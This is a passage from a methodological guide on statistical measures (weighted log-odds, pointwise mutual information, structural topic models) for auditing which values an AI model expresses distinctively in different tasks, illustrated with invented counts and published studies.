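The first method subtracted one party's rate for each word from the other's. This favoured common words, so "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" dominated the Republican one. Analysts often delete such words in advance, but here that would also have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, and kept "Senate", a frequent word that the method wrongly treated as Democratic.

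Odds ratios had the opposite fault. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, a higher ratio than the 5.4 for "baby" or "babies", which seems more informative. Words used by only one party had infinite ratios. Adding a small constant to each count made the ratios finite but left obscure words at the top, including the stems of "bankruptcy" and "Chinese".

Dividing the log-odds ratio by its standard error removed most of these oddities. The Republican list now featured words about the baby and the details of the procedure, and the Democratic list featured words about women and their right to choose. A few common words, such as "the", "of" and "not", still ranked high.

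The informative prior removed "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be" from the top 20 Republican words, and the stems of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced them. Monroe and colleagues based the prior on word frequencies in Senate speeches on all topics, and gave it the weight of 500 words per party per day, roughly the average amount that each party spoke on a topic.

Monroe and colleagues judged each list by whether its words captured the substance of the debate, which they called semantic validity. Such judgments are weak evidence that one measure is more accurate than another. They had no independent record of which words were partisan, so they couldn't count errors, and readers who know a debate tend to prefer a list that matches what they already believe. Some of the odd words also had a real connection to abortion. As they acknowledged, a Democratic senator had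 proposed amending a bankruptcy bill to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid fines. An auditor looking for unexpected values could easily reject a real discovery like this because it looked strange.

A more persuasive check used a related method with a different prior, the Laplace distribution, which shrinks most differences to zero and so gives a short list of words. On speeches congratulating sports teams, where the parties should have little to disagree about, it found only a handful of words that differed, all by very small amounts. A similar check for values would be to divide one task's conversations at random into two groups and count the values the method marks as distinctive.

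### The invented values, with weak and strong priors

The present-or-absent version needs only the counts for each value and a choice of prior. Suppose the analyst adds 10,000 imaginary conversations to relationship advice and 10,000 to all other tasks combined, with each value appearing at its overall rate. Healthy boundaries has an overall rate of 0.5 percent, so each group gains 50 imaginary conversations with the value and 9,950 without it. The odds become 250 ÷ 11,750 in relationship advice and 350 ÷ 107,650 elsewhere.

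| Value (invented counts) | Log-odds ratio, no prior | Log-odds ratio, with prior | z, no prior | z, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.27 | 0.05 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Healthy boundaries | 3.59 | 1.88 | 38.0 | 22.5 |
| Filial piety | 4.99 | 3.08 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Without the prior, the three values rank in the same order as under G². Their z-scores are fairly close to the square roots of their G² scores, which are 5.2 for helpfulness, 30.4 for healthy boundaries and 4.4 for filial piety. With the prior, all three scores fall, and filial piety now ranks above helpfulness even though it appears in only four conversations.

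The imaginary conversations outnumber the 2,000 real ones in relationship advice by five to one, so each estimated rate is one sixth the task's own rate and five sixths the overall rate. Helpfulness drops from 28 percent to 23.8 percent, close to its overall rate of 23 percent. Filial piety drops from 0.15 percent to 0.028 percent, still seven times its overall rate. Shrinkage almost erases small differences but leaves very large ones substantial. The informative prior therefore mainly demotes common values with slight differences, just as it demoted "the" in the Senate speeches. A separate step, dividing by the standard error, holds back rare values.

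The strength of the prior is the analyst's choice, and it changes the result:

| Imaginary conversations added to each group | z, helpfulness | z, healthy boundaries | z, filial piety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 38.0 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 37.6 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 34.3 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 10.3 | 1.7 |

Healthy boundaries stays first throughout. Helpfulness and filial piety swap ranks at about 2,000 imaginary conversations, where both have a z-score of 3.8. At 100,000, neither reaches the usual threshold of 1.96. An uninformative prior can even raise a rare value's z-score. Adding half a conversation with the value and half a conversation without it to each group raises the z-score for filial piety from 4.3 to 4.9, because the extra counts reduce the standard error proportionally more than the difference.

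Published methods cover much of this range. Kessler's *Classy words* describes three ways to set the prior's strength. The first is the fixed amount that Monroe and colleagues used. The second, which Kessler attributes to Jurafsky and colleagues, uses the raw counts of the background collection. If that collection were the whole invented corpus, the scores would be those in the last row of the table. The third, used in Kessler's software Scattertext, makes the prior ten times as large as each group, which would give scores of 17.5 for healthy boundaries, 2.9 for filial piety and 1.6 for helpfulness.

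Kessler found the same kind of reordering in about 4,900 film reviews, using plot descriptions as the background. As the prior grew stronger, "winning", a rare word that occurred only in positive reviews, overtook more common words associated with praise. When Kessler scaled the prior the way Monroe and colleagues did, "fun" and "entertaining" no longer reached the threshold.

### From senators to language models

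Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, applied the method to text from language models. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 90 descriptions of imaginary people for each of 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity, giving 2,700 in total. To find the words that distinguished Asian women, for example, they compared the descriptions of Asian women with those of White people and with those of men. They used the other texts in the dataset as the prior and kept only words with a z-score above 1.96 in both comparisons. The method revealed stereotypes that an existing list of stereotype words had missed. These stereotypes consisted of positive or harmless-looking words, such as those about the resilience of women from minority groups.

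Cheng and colleagues also found distinctive words by training a classifier to tell the groups apart and by measuring how far two word distributions diverge. The top words from the three methods overlapped considerably. This agreement is better support than a list that looks sensible, although all three methods analysed the same text, so any fault in the text would affect them all.

Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, used a similar design to study feedback on schoolwork. They gave the same 600 essays by eighth-grade students to two OpenAI models and two Meta models, and varied what the prompt said about the student. In one comparison, the prompt described the student as Black or as White. They kept words that had a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96 and appeared at least 30 times, then focused on those that were significant for more than one model. Feedback for students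 described as Black used words such as "great", "powerful" and "experience" more often, and words such as "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. Because the essays were identical, differences in the students' writing could not explain the result, which is a level of control that conversation logs rarely allow.

A z-score doesn't measure how much the feedback changed, so Tan and colleagues also measured what share of the words in each piece of feedback came from the relevant top-20 list. Telling the model that a student was learning English raised that share from 4.9 percent to about 8.7 percent. Some increase was to be expected, because they had chosen the words for being more common in the same feedback. When they generated new feedback using only names that suggest a race or gender, the effects were smaller and less consistent. Auditors can avoid choosing and measuring distinctive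 values in the same conversations by choosing them in one half and measuring their rates in the other.

Developers also use weighted log-odds to change what a model writes. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) scores tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces, by how strongly they are associated with text that has a desired characteristic. It then makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely during generation. *DLM-SWAI* (2026) builds similar scores for properties such as non-toxicity, for diffusion language models.

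*InsideOut* (2025), which looks for words typical of the interview scripts that models write about different cultures, uses a version of the formula that works only if the groups are about the same size. It divides a word's count in one group by its count in the other and leaves out the group totals. In the invented corpus, this version would make healthy boundaries look underrepresented in relationship advice, with a z-score of −4.4, only because the value's count is 200 there and 300 in the other group.

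Other studies still use plain odds ratios. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) used them to rank words in targeted messages written by language models. The top ten adjectives for one Mistral model included "nuclear" and "pawsitive", which look like the same kind of result as "April".

### Where the scores can mislead

A prior should describe what the analyst knew before seeing the counts. Monroe and colleagues conceded that their prior used some data twice, because the abortion speeches also contributed to the Senate-wide frequencies, but nearly all of its information came from speeches on other topics. Later users have been less careful. Tan and colleagues built their prior entirely from the two sets of feedback they were comparing. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* uses the combined counts of its two collections as the prior, which adds as much imaginary data as there is real data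 in both collections.

Because the analyst uses the data twice, the background rate partly reflects the difference under study. For example, much of the overall rate for healthy boundaries comes from relationship advice. If the analyst based the 10,000 imaginary conversations on the other tasks alone, each group would gain about 31 appearances of the value instead of 50, and the z-score would be 21.5 instead of 22.5. This change is small, but it would be larger if relationship advice made up half of the corpus.

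The prior has a greater effect on what the threshold means. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a chance result only when the score comes from real data alone. With 10,000 imaginary conversations in each group, helpfulness would need an original z-score of about 4.6 to reach 1.96 after shrinkage. The prior therefore makes the test much stricter than the stated threshold implies, by an amount that depends on the prior chosen. An analyst who needs to limit the number of chance results should calculate significance without the prior, or find the threshold by shuffling the task labels many times and recording how high the scores go.

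Readers often can't tell how strong a prior was. Tan and colleagues describe where their prior came from but give no figure for its strength. *InsideOut* specifies only that the constant is above zero. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) gives the full formula but describes its constant only as small. Software packages have no standard setting either. The documentation example for *fightin words* adds 0.05 to every word, while topica adds a flat amount by default and makes the informative prior optional.

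The z-score still grows with the amount of data. If the invented corpus were ten times as large and the prior stayed at 10,000 conversations per group, the score for helpfulness would rise about sixfold, from 2.3 to 13.9. An adjusted residual would rise only about threefold. The z-score rises more because the prior loses influence as real conversations accumulate. In Tan and colleagues' lists, about 90 percent of the top 20 words were significant with 300 essays per condition, and all of them were with 600. They took this as a sign that their sample was large enough, and the themes had settled by 300 essays. But with 600 essays, significance no longer distinguished one top word from another.

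Because of this growth, analysts can't safely compare scores between tasks of different sizes. Monroe and colleagues used the spread of z-scores across all words to track how polarised the two parties were on each topic over time. That spread can widen because senators disagree more or because they talk more.

Comparing scores can mislead even when they are not z-scores. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar et al., 2026) compared the language of two stress-management chatbots using SAGE, a related method that measures how far each word's frequency departs from a shared background. "Recovery" scored 1.03 for one chatbot and "happened" scored 0.77 for the other. Shimgekar and colleagues warn against comparing these two scores because the chatbots contributed different amounts of text to the background. An auditor would face the same problem when comparing the score for healthy boundaries in relationship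 advice with the score for historical accuracy in essay writing, if one task supplied far more of the background than the other.

Finally, the variance formula assumes that conversations are independent, as G² does.

### What an auditor can say

In the invented corpus, an auditor could report that healthy boundaries was the most distinctive of the three values in relationship advice with every prior from none to 100,000 imaginary conversations per group. The order of helpfulness and filial piety depends on the prior, so the auditor should not treat it as a finding.

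Any report that uses shrunk log-odds ratios has to include the source and strength of the prior, along with the original rates. For healthy boundaries, the shrunk ratio corresponds to odds 6.5 times as high in relationship advice as elsewhere, while the raw counts give odds 36 times as high. The lower figure is deliberately cautious, which suits a ranking, but it understates the difference in the logs.

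An auditor should be equally careful about values that are left off the list. Under Scattertext's rule, helpfulness scores below 1.96, although the original counts are strong evidence that it is more common in relationship advice. The auditor could say that the difference was too small to stand out under the chosen prior, but not that there was no difference.

An auditor can make a stronger claim if a pattern appears in a second set of conversations. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* calculates each word's z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks words by the lower of the two, so a word has to be distinctive on both to rank high. An auditor could do the same with conversations from two months or two corpora. The top words may differ between the two sets. When Tan and colleagues analysed their two essay assignments separately, the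 top words overlapped by 63 to 72 percent for attributes such as low achievement and lack of motivation, but by only 24 to 38 percent for race and gender. Many of the unmatched words were near-synonyms, so an auditor would need to merge similar values before concluding that a pattern had not repeated.

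## Pointwise mutual information: ranking by how far a value exceeds expectation

Weighted log-odds hold back differences that are small and differences that rest on little data. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does neither. The analyst divides a value's observed count in a task by its expected count and takes the logarithm:

PMI = log₂(observed ÷ expected)

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits. As with Log Ratio, each extra bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected frequency, and a score of 0 means the two are equal. A negative score means the value appears less often than expected.

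Because the expected count is row total × column total ÷ grand total, the ratio can also be written as

observed ÷ expected = (observed ÷ column total) ÷ (row total ÷ grand total)

The first bracket is the value's share of the task's conversations, and the second is its share of all conversations. Healthy boundaries appears in 10 percent of relationship conversations and 0.5 percent of all conversations, so the ratio is 20 and the PMI is 4.32 bits. Some researchers leave out the logarithm and report the observed-to-expected ratio, which ranks values in the same order.

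*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) introduced PMI to the study of language. Psychologists had measured which words people associate, such as "doctor" and "nurse", by questioning thousands of subjects about a few hundred words. Church and Hanks wanted to estimate these associations for tens of thousands of words, partly to help dictionary makers. They took the formula from information theory and applied it to pairs of words within five words of each other in news stories. As a rough rule, they found that pairs tended to be interesting if they scored above 3 bits, which means they occurred together more than eight times as often as expected by chance.

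### The case for a plain ratio

A reader with no statistical training can understand that the model expressed healthy boundaries in relationship advice at 20 times its usual rate. A G² of 923 or a z-score of 22.5 is harder to interpret.

Unlike G² and z-scores, the ratio doesn't grow with sample size. In an example from Church and Hanks, the phrase "set off" scored 6.1 bits in a mainly British collection of 7.3 million words and 6.2 bits in 44 million words of American news.

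An analyst can compute PMI from any table of counts, including published totals, without choosing a prior. Counting recorded values instead of conversations shifts every PMI in the task by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. In the earlier example, every PMI falls by 0.32 bits.

### Why three conversations come first

| Value (invented counts) | Observed | Expected | Observed ÷ expected | PMI (bits) |
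|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 560 | 460 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
| Healthy boundaries | 200 | 10 | 20 | 4.32 |
| Filial piety | 3 | 0.08 | 37.5 | 5.23 |

Filial piety ranks first because three of its four appearances are in relationship advice. Within a single task, every value's expected count is the same fraction of its total count, here 2 percent. Ranking values by PMI therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the share of their appearances that fall in the task, regardless of how many conversations that share is based on.

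Unlike G², PMI is not weighted by the observed count. Each term in the sum for G² is a PMI, in natural logarithms, multiplied by that count. Multiplying the scores above by the observed counts gives 159 for helpfulness, 864 for healthy boundaries and 16 for filial piety, which ranks the three values in the same order as G².

Pointwise mutual information also ranks rare words too high. Church and Hanks published scores for the objects of the verb "drink" in a year of Associated Press stories. Martinis came first with 12.6 bits, based on three occurrences. Water, with 43 occurrences, scored 7.2 and came second from last.

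### A ceiling that depends on rarity

PMI has an upper limit, which differs from value to value. At most, 100 percent of a value's appearances can fall in one task. Relationship advice makes up 2 percent of the invented corpus, so the highest possible ratio there is 100 ÷ 2, or 50, which gives a PMI of 5.64 bits. A value that appears only once in the corpus automatically reaches the limit for its task, so a single mistaken label could top the list.

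A common value cannot get that far. Helpfulness appears in 23,000 conversations, and only 2,000 of them could be relationship advice. Even if all 2,000 expressed it, the ratio would be 2,000 ÷ 460, or 4.3, and the PMI 2.12 bits. Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, combines the two limits:

PMI ≤ the smaller of −log₂(value's share of the corpus) and −log₂(task's share of the corpus)

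Rarer values therefore have a higher ceiling until they are as rare as the task. For values rarer than that, the ceiling depends only on the size of the task, and smaller tasks have higher ceilings. In a task with 200 conversations instead of 2,000, the ceiling for a rare value would be 500 times the expected count, or 8.97 bits. In an average base-level task in *Values in the Wild*, with about 46 conversations, a value could reach more than 6,700 times its expected count.

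Rarity also raises PMI scores that are well below the ceiling. Williams kept the odds ratio between two events at 16 while making both rarer. PMI was 0.68 bits when each event had a probability of one half, 2.29 bits at one in ten and 3.96 bits at one in a thousand. Measured by the odds ratio, the association was equally strong each time, but the events went from occurring together 1.6 times as often as expected by chance to almost 16 times as often.

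The reason is that the task is part of its own baseline. Williams illustrates this with old smallpox records from Sheffield, where about 12 percent of the patients were unvaccinated and half of these died. The death rate for all patients was 10 percent, so unvaccinated patients died at 4.9 times the overall rate. If half of the patients had been unvaccinated, with the same risk in each group, the overall death rate would have been 27 percent and the ratio only 1.8. Similarly, if relationship advice made up half of the invented corpus, with the rate of healthy boundaries still 10 percent there and unchanged elsewhere, the ratio would fall from 20 to 1.9. Log Ratio avoids this problem by comparing the task with only the other tasks.

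### Repairs

Since 1990, researchers have proposed many ways to keep rare items from dominating. The oldest is to ignore small counts. Church and Hanks left out pairs that occurred five times or fewer, a threshold they called "simple but arbitrary". This threshold would remove filial piety, but a value that appeared six times, always in relationship advice, would pass and get the maximum score. A minimum expected count is stricter. If the minimum is 5, a value must appear at least 250 times in the invented corpus to be scored in relationship advice. This keeps rare values from dominating the ranking, but it also hides any that an auditor ought to see.

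Positive PMI deals with the other end of the scale. A value that never appears in a task has a PMI of minus infinity, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and a large table has many such cells. The analyst replaces every negative score with zero:

positive PMI = max(PMI, 0)

Positive PMI loses little for rare items, but it discards real findings for common ones. Church and Hanks pointed out that two words that each occur ten times per million words would appear together so seldom by chance that no corpus of the time was large enough to show them co-occurring less often than that. Filial piety has an expected count of 0.08 in relationship advice, so an auditor would learn nothing from finding none there. But a value with an expected count of 100 and an observed count of 25 has a PMI of −2 bits, and an auditor may well want to know why the model expresses it so seldom in that task.

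Positive PMI leaves the top of the list unchanged, so rare items still dominate it, as Levy, Goldberg and Dagan note in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (2015). A stricter version subtracts log₂ k from each PMI before replacing negative scores with zero. With k set to 5, a value has to occur more than five times as often as expected to score above zero, which filial piety would do easily.

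Normalised PMI, which Bouma introduced in 2009, divides the score by its largest possible value for a given joint count:

normalised PMI = PMI ÷ −log₂(observed ÷ grand total)

The result ranges from −1, when value and task never occur together, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when neither occurs without the other. Rare combinations have a large divisor, which lowers their scores. Healthy boundaries now ranks first with 0.48, ahead of filial piety with 0.35 and helpfulness with 0.04. But the penalty is mild. A value that appeared in only one conversation, about relationships, would score 0.34, higher than the 0.19 for a value that appeared in 80 relationship conversations, four times its expected count.

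Levy and colleagues adapted a further repair, context distribution smoothing, from software that learns numerical representations of words. The analyst raises each value's total to a power below 1, usually 0.75, before calculating its share:

smoothed share of a value = total^0.75 ÷ sum of every value's total^0.75

Raising each value's total to the power of 0.75 before calculating expected counts makes rare values look more common than they are, which increases their expected counts and lowers their PMI. The more common of two values gains one bit relative to the other for every factor of 16 between their totals. Healthy boundaries appears 125 times as often as filial piety, so it gains 1.74 bits and moves from 0.91 bits behind to 0.83 bits ahead.

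This smoothing improved the performance of word representations on similarity and analogy tests by more than 3 points per task on average. Levy and colleagues suspected that the improvement came partly from reducing the effect of rare words. It is unknown whether 0.75 is a sensible power for values. The smoothed score also loses PMI's main attraction, because it no longer corresponds to a value's usual rate.

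None of these formulas shows how uncertain a score is. A confidence interval does, by giving the range of ratios that are reasonably compatible with the counts. For each value, the analyst can calculate an exact 95 percent interval for the share of its appearances that fall in the task, then divide both ends by the task's 2 percent share of the corpus:

| Value (invented counts) | Observed ÷ expected | 95 percent interval | Normalised PMI |
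|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.04 |
| Healthy boundaries | 20 | 17.8 to 22.2 | 0.48 |
| Filial piety | 37.5 | 9.7 to 49.7 | 0.35 |

Ranking by the lower end of the interval puts healthy boundaries first. *Measuring Keyness* (Evert, 2022) recommends a version of this for keywords. This version uses Log Ratio instead of PMI, widens each interval to allow for the number of words tested, and ranks each word by the end of the interval nearer to zero. If the interval includes zero, the word scores zero. In a table of 1,000 values, healthy boundaries would score about 4.5, which corresponds to a rate 22 times as high as in other tasks. Helpfulness would score 0.03 and filial piety zero.

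Evert argues that this method handles rare words better than filtering by significance and then ranking by effect size, which hardly reduces the bias towards rare words. It needs no minimum count and works for values that never appear in the reference set. But a value with a score of zero may still be distinctive if the corpus is too small to show it. The intervals also treat every conversation as independent.

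Drug regulators have faced the same problem. They call the ratio of observed to expected reports the relative reporting ratio, and the US Food and Drug Administration uses it to find side effects that patients report unusually often with a particular drug. A serious side effect, like an unusual value, can matter even if it is rare. Williams describes a method that DuMouchel proposed in 1999 for pulling unreliable ratios towards 1. It assumes that most drugs and side effects are unrelated and a few are strongly related, and it gives the data more weight as the counts grow. A much simpler version adds 1 to both counts. This would lower the ratio for healthy boundaries from 20 to 18.3 and the ratio for filial piety from 37.5 to 3.7.

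### Evidence from measuring bias

The clearest comparison of these variants on a large set of labels is an image recognition paper, *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2021). Aka, Burke and colleagues used Open Images, a collection of millions of pictures with nearly 20,000 different labels, most of them generated by a classifier. They looked for labels that the classifier attached disproportionately to pictures also labelled "woman" or "man". For each label, they subtracted its PMI with "man" from its PMI with "woman", then did the same with other measures.

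| Measure | Number of images per label, top 100 labels |
|---|---|
| Difference in PMI | 15 to 10,551 |
| Difference in normalised PMI | 34 to 270,748 |
| Difference in percentages | 6,104 to 785,045 |

The PMI list of labels skewed towards women included the rare labels "Dido Flip" (a hairstyle, with 140 images) and "Treggings" (126 images). The percentage list included the common labels "Happiness" and "Fashion", each with more than 100,000 images. The normalised PMI list included both rare and common labels, such as "Dido Flip" and "Long Hair" (56,832 images). Another proposed correction to PMI, which squares the joint probability, produced the same top 100 labels as plain PMI.

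In theory, subtracting one PMI from another should remove the effect of a label's overall frequency, because that frequency is in both scores and cancels out. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the label's rates in the two groups. Aka and colleagues found that rare labels still rose to the top. This was due to sampling noise, since some rare labels had only one image in one of the groups, which made the ratio very large.

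They concluded that normalised PMI was the most useful measure, because common labels with moderate differences also need auditing. But they had no independent record of which associations the classifier had learned, so the comparison shows that normalised PMI gives a more varied list, but not whether that list contains fewer errors.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2022) found that a PMI-based measure of gender bias in text had no clear dependence on word frequency. This is compatible with the result above if rare words score too high about as often as they score too low. Their average score would then be about right, but they would still have most of the extreme scores and so make up most of the top 100 words an analyst might read.

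Later work by Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2023), *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts*, showed how to tell which scores to trust. They measured a word's gender bias as the difference between its PMI with a set of female words and its PMI with a set of male words. This difference corresponds to a ratio of likelihoods. "Nurse", for example, was 3.73 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones. Bias scores from word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that most researchers used, can't be interpreted this way, although the two approaches gave similar results when compared with real gender gaps.

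The difference is also close to a log-odds ratio when the word is rare in both contexts. The analyst can therefore use the standard error from weighted log-odds, without the prior, to compute a confidence interval and a significance test for each word. When relationship advice is compared with all other tasks, healthy boundaries has an odds ratio of 36 (95 percent interval 30 to 44), and filial piety has an odds ratio of 147 (15 to about 1,400). The analyst reports the size of the difference and its uncertainty separately, instead of dividing one by the other as in weighted log-odds.

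### Observed-to-expected ratios in posts about an AI agent

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, applied the ratio to users' values rather than a model's. They studied Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. They used language models to select first-person accounts from 1.1 million posts and comments made between January and April 2026, and to label each account with one main value, the part of the agent concerned, and whether the value was met. The analysis covered 73,093 posts.

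Ma and colleagues used a list of 21 values, 12 from an established list in design research and nine that they developed for AI agents, such as affordability and meaningful human control. Five values accounted for 71 percent of the posts, led by autonomy and dependability with about 20 percent each. Four others each appeared in fewer than 250 posts. To avoid comparisons based on very few posts, they combined the 21 values into six groups before comparing the groups with 18 parts of the agent.

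| Value group | Part of the agent | Share of group's posts | Share of all posts | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewability | Human oversight (when the agent must ask) | 24.6% | 2.7% | 9.2 |
| Bounded reach | Environment access (what the agent can reach) | 46.5% | 8.2% | 5.7 |
| Affordable operation | Resource accounting (what a run costs) | 54.4% | 13.0% | 4.2 |
| Equitable access | System access (installing and logging in) | 44.7% | 11.6% | 3.9 |
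| Dependable operation | Model core (the underlying language model) | 39.6% | 26.4% | 1.5 |

The last row shows why percentages alone would have been misleading. People who wrote about dependability mentioned the underlying model more than anything else, but so did everyone else. Error handling, with a ratio of 3.7, distinguished their posts better. Ma and colleagues concluded that users' values were linked mainly to the conditions they set around the agent's work, such as costs and permissions, and less to the model's output.

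The ceiling also affects these figures. Affordable operation accounts for about 23 percent of all posts, so no part of the agent could have a ratio above about 4.4 in that group. Reviewability accounts for about 10 percent, so its maximum is about 10. The ratios of 4.2 and 9.2 are both close to these limits. The lower ratio does not indicate a weaker link, because 96 percent of all posts about resource accounting fell under affordable operation, and 90 percent of those about human oversight fell under reviewability.

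Beside the ratios for single cells, the study reports Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the rows and columns of a whole table are related:

V = √(chi-square ÷ (grand total × (k − 1)))

Here k is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. V ranges from 0 to 1 and, like PMI, does not grow with sample size. V was 0.51 between value groups and parts of the agent, a strong association. V doesn't show which cells are responsible, so the ratios are still needed.

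Grouping the values kept the counts large. In the two tables that involve the outcomes users reported, such as saving time or exposing their data, the smallest expected counts were 36.8 and 297.6. Even at 36.8, chance would typically change the ratio by only about 16 percent. But grouping loses detail, because a group's ratio doesn't show which of its values produced the association.

Ma and colleagues also used a different kind of expected count to study whether users' values were met. Values were met in 48 percent of posts about affordable operation, compared with 55 percent of all posts. But most posts about affordable operation concerned the agent's resource accounting, where values were met only 35 percent of the time across the whole sample. The rate for affordable operation was 3.5 percentage points higher than expected given which parts of the agent those posts discussed.

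### Using PMI in an audit

Ranking by PMI finds the values whose rates in a task exceed their rates in the whole corpus by the largest factor. For example, an auditor could report that the model expressed healthy boundaries in 10 percent of relationship conversations, which is 20 times its overall rate (95 percent interval 17.8 to 22.2 times). This ratio can be compared with one from a sample of a different size, as long as the task makes up a similar share of both samples.

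For filial piety, the count is more informative than the ratio. An auditor who reports that "three of the four conversations labelled with filial piety were about relationships" gives readers both the result and the small number of conversations behind it. If such a value matters, the next step is to read the conversations or collect more of them.

The top-ranked value may not be typical of the task. For example, the model expressed helpfulness in 28 percent of relationship conversations, far more often than any value ranked above it. An auditor who compares ratios between tasks of very different sizes should also give the highest possible ratio for each task.

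A value can also have a high ratio when users almost never see it. If the model expressed deception in 0.02 percent of a task's conversations and 0.001 percent of all conversations, the ratio would be 20, the same as for healthy boundaries, but only one in 5,000 of the task's conversations would contain it. Whether that is alarming depends on what happened in those conversations, so the auditor should report the rate beside the ratio.

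## Structural topic models: estimating themes and their link to tasks together

Keyness statistics, weighted log-odds and PMI start from a finished table of values and tasks, whereas a structural topic model (STM) can start from the words. The analyst supplies documents and known attributes of each, such as the task, the user's language and the version of the AI model. The STM then identifies groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics or themes, and estimates how the share of each theme varies with those attributes.

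### Ordinary topic models

A topic model represents a theme as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, that add up to 1. One theme might give high probabilities to "partner", "respect" and "boundaries", and another to "deadline", "schedule" and "priority". Each document is a mixture of themes, for example 70 percent relationships and 30 percent planning.

The model treats every word as the result of two random draws. The first picks a theme from the document's mixture, and the second picks a word according to that theme's word probabilities. This assumption is unrealistic, but it lets software infer from the words which themes and mixtures best explain them. Words that often appear in the same documents get high probabilities in the same theme.

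The most influential topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), dates from 2003. The analyst has to choose the number of themes, K, in advance, and the model ignores word order. Jiang, Liu and Fisher (2026), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic*, point out that "a dog eats a donut" and "a donut eats a dog" have identical word counts. This matters when studying values, because advice to compromise and advice never to compromise use nearly the same words.

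### How attributes enter the model

LDA uses only a document's words. *Topic Models Conditioned on Arbitrary Features with Dirichlet-multinomial Regression* (2012) describes a model in which a document's known features also shift its expected mixture of themes. Roberts, Stewart and Airoldi (2016), in *A Model of Text for Experimentation in the Social Sciences*, built the structural topic model on this idea and used it to measure how news agencies affected which topics their reports covered and how the reports discussed them. As *Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018) explains, the model also builds on the correlated topic model, which allows some themes to occur together more than others, and on SAGE, the method used in the comparison of stress-management chatbots described earlier.

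Attributes can affect a document in two ways. Prevalence is how much of the document belongs to each theme. The model gives every theme a score and converts the scores into shares:

score of a theme = baseline + effect of task + effect of language + random variation

share of a theme = exp(score of the theme) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all themes

In symbols, the shares θ of document d follow a logistic-normal distribution:

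θ_d ~ LogisticNormal(X_d γ, Σ)

Here X_d holds the document's attributes and γ holds the effect of each attribute on each theme. Σ describes how much theme scores vary among documents with the same attributes, and which themes rise and fall together. One theme is the reference, with a score of zero.

Content is how a theme is worded. In a theme about respect, for example, "partner" may be more likely in relationship advice and "colleague" in career advice. The probabilities of the words in theme k are

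β_d,k ∝ exp(m + κ_k + κ_y + κ_y,k)

For each word, m reflects how common the word is overall, κ_k how much more or less common it is in theme k, κ_y how much more or less common it is in documents from group y, and κ_y,k any further difference specific to that theme and group together. The symbol ∝ means that the model rescales the results to add up to 1. An analyst can use many attributes for prevalence but only one for content, although that one could have a category for every combination of task and language.

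### A specification with task and language

Suppose an analyst wants to compare career advice with relationship advice in English and Japanese. Each document is the list of values the labeller recorded in one conversation, written in English whatever language the user wrote in. If the analyst used the untranslated responses instead, the themes would mostly separate English from Japanese, because the two languages share few words.

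In the notation of the statistical language R, the specification is

prevalence ~ task + language

*Temporal dynamics of teen crisis help-seeking following hurricanes* uses the same form for conversations with a crisis service. Its model has 12 themes and two attributes, the period relative to a hurricane and whether the storm occurred during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Suppose the invented model has three themes: boundaries and respect, planning and efficiency, and accuracy and clarity. In English career advice, their scores are −2, 0 and 0. Relationship advice adds 1.5 to the score for boundaries and respect, and Japanese subtracts 0.5. Without random variation, the shares are:

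| Conversation (invented figures) | Score, boundaries and respect | Share, boundaries and respect |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice, English | −2.0 | 6.3% |
| Relationship advice, English | −0.5 | 23.3% |
| Career advice, Japanese | −2.5 | 3.9% |
| Relationship advice, Japanese | −1.0 | 15.5% |

If 90 percent of the relationship conversations but half of the career conversations were in English, a simple comparison of the two tasks would give a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Part of that gap would come from language, since it would be 14.3 points with equal shares of English and Japanese in both tasks.

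This specification assumes that relationship advice adds the same 1.5 to the score in both languages. An analyst who doubts this can add an interaction, written task × language, to estimate a separate effect for each combination.

### Fitting the model and estimating an effect

*stm* (Roberts, Stewart and Tingley, 2019) describes the free software that most users rely on. The software had a new release in September 2025 (CRAN, *Package {stm}*, 2025). No formula gives the best themes directly, so the software alternates between two steps. It estimates each document's mixture of themes while holding the themes and attribute effects constant, then re-estimates the themes and effects from those mixtures. It stops when another round barely improves the fit. Priors limit the size of the estimated effects, much as adding imaginary conversations limits the size of a log-odds ratio.

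The result includes an estimated share of every theme in every document. An analyst could take these shares as exact and compare their averages, but the comparison would then look more certain than it is. The software therefore uses a procedure called the method of composition:

1. Draw a plausible set of shares for all the documents, given the uncertainty about each one.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the shares from the attributes.
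3. Draw a plausible set of effects, given the uncertainty of that regression.
4. Repeat many times and combine the results.

The spread of the combined effects gives a confidence interval that covers both kinds of uncertainty.

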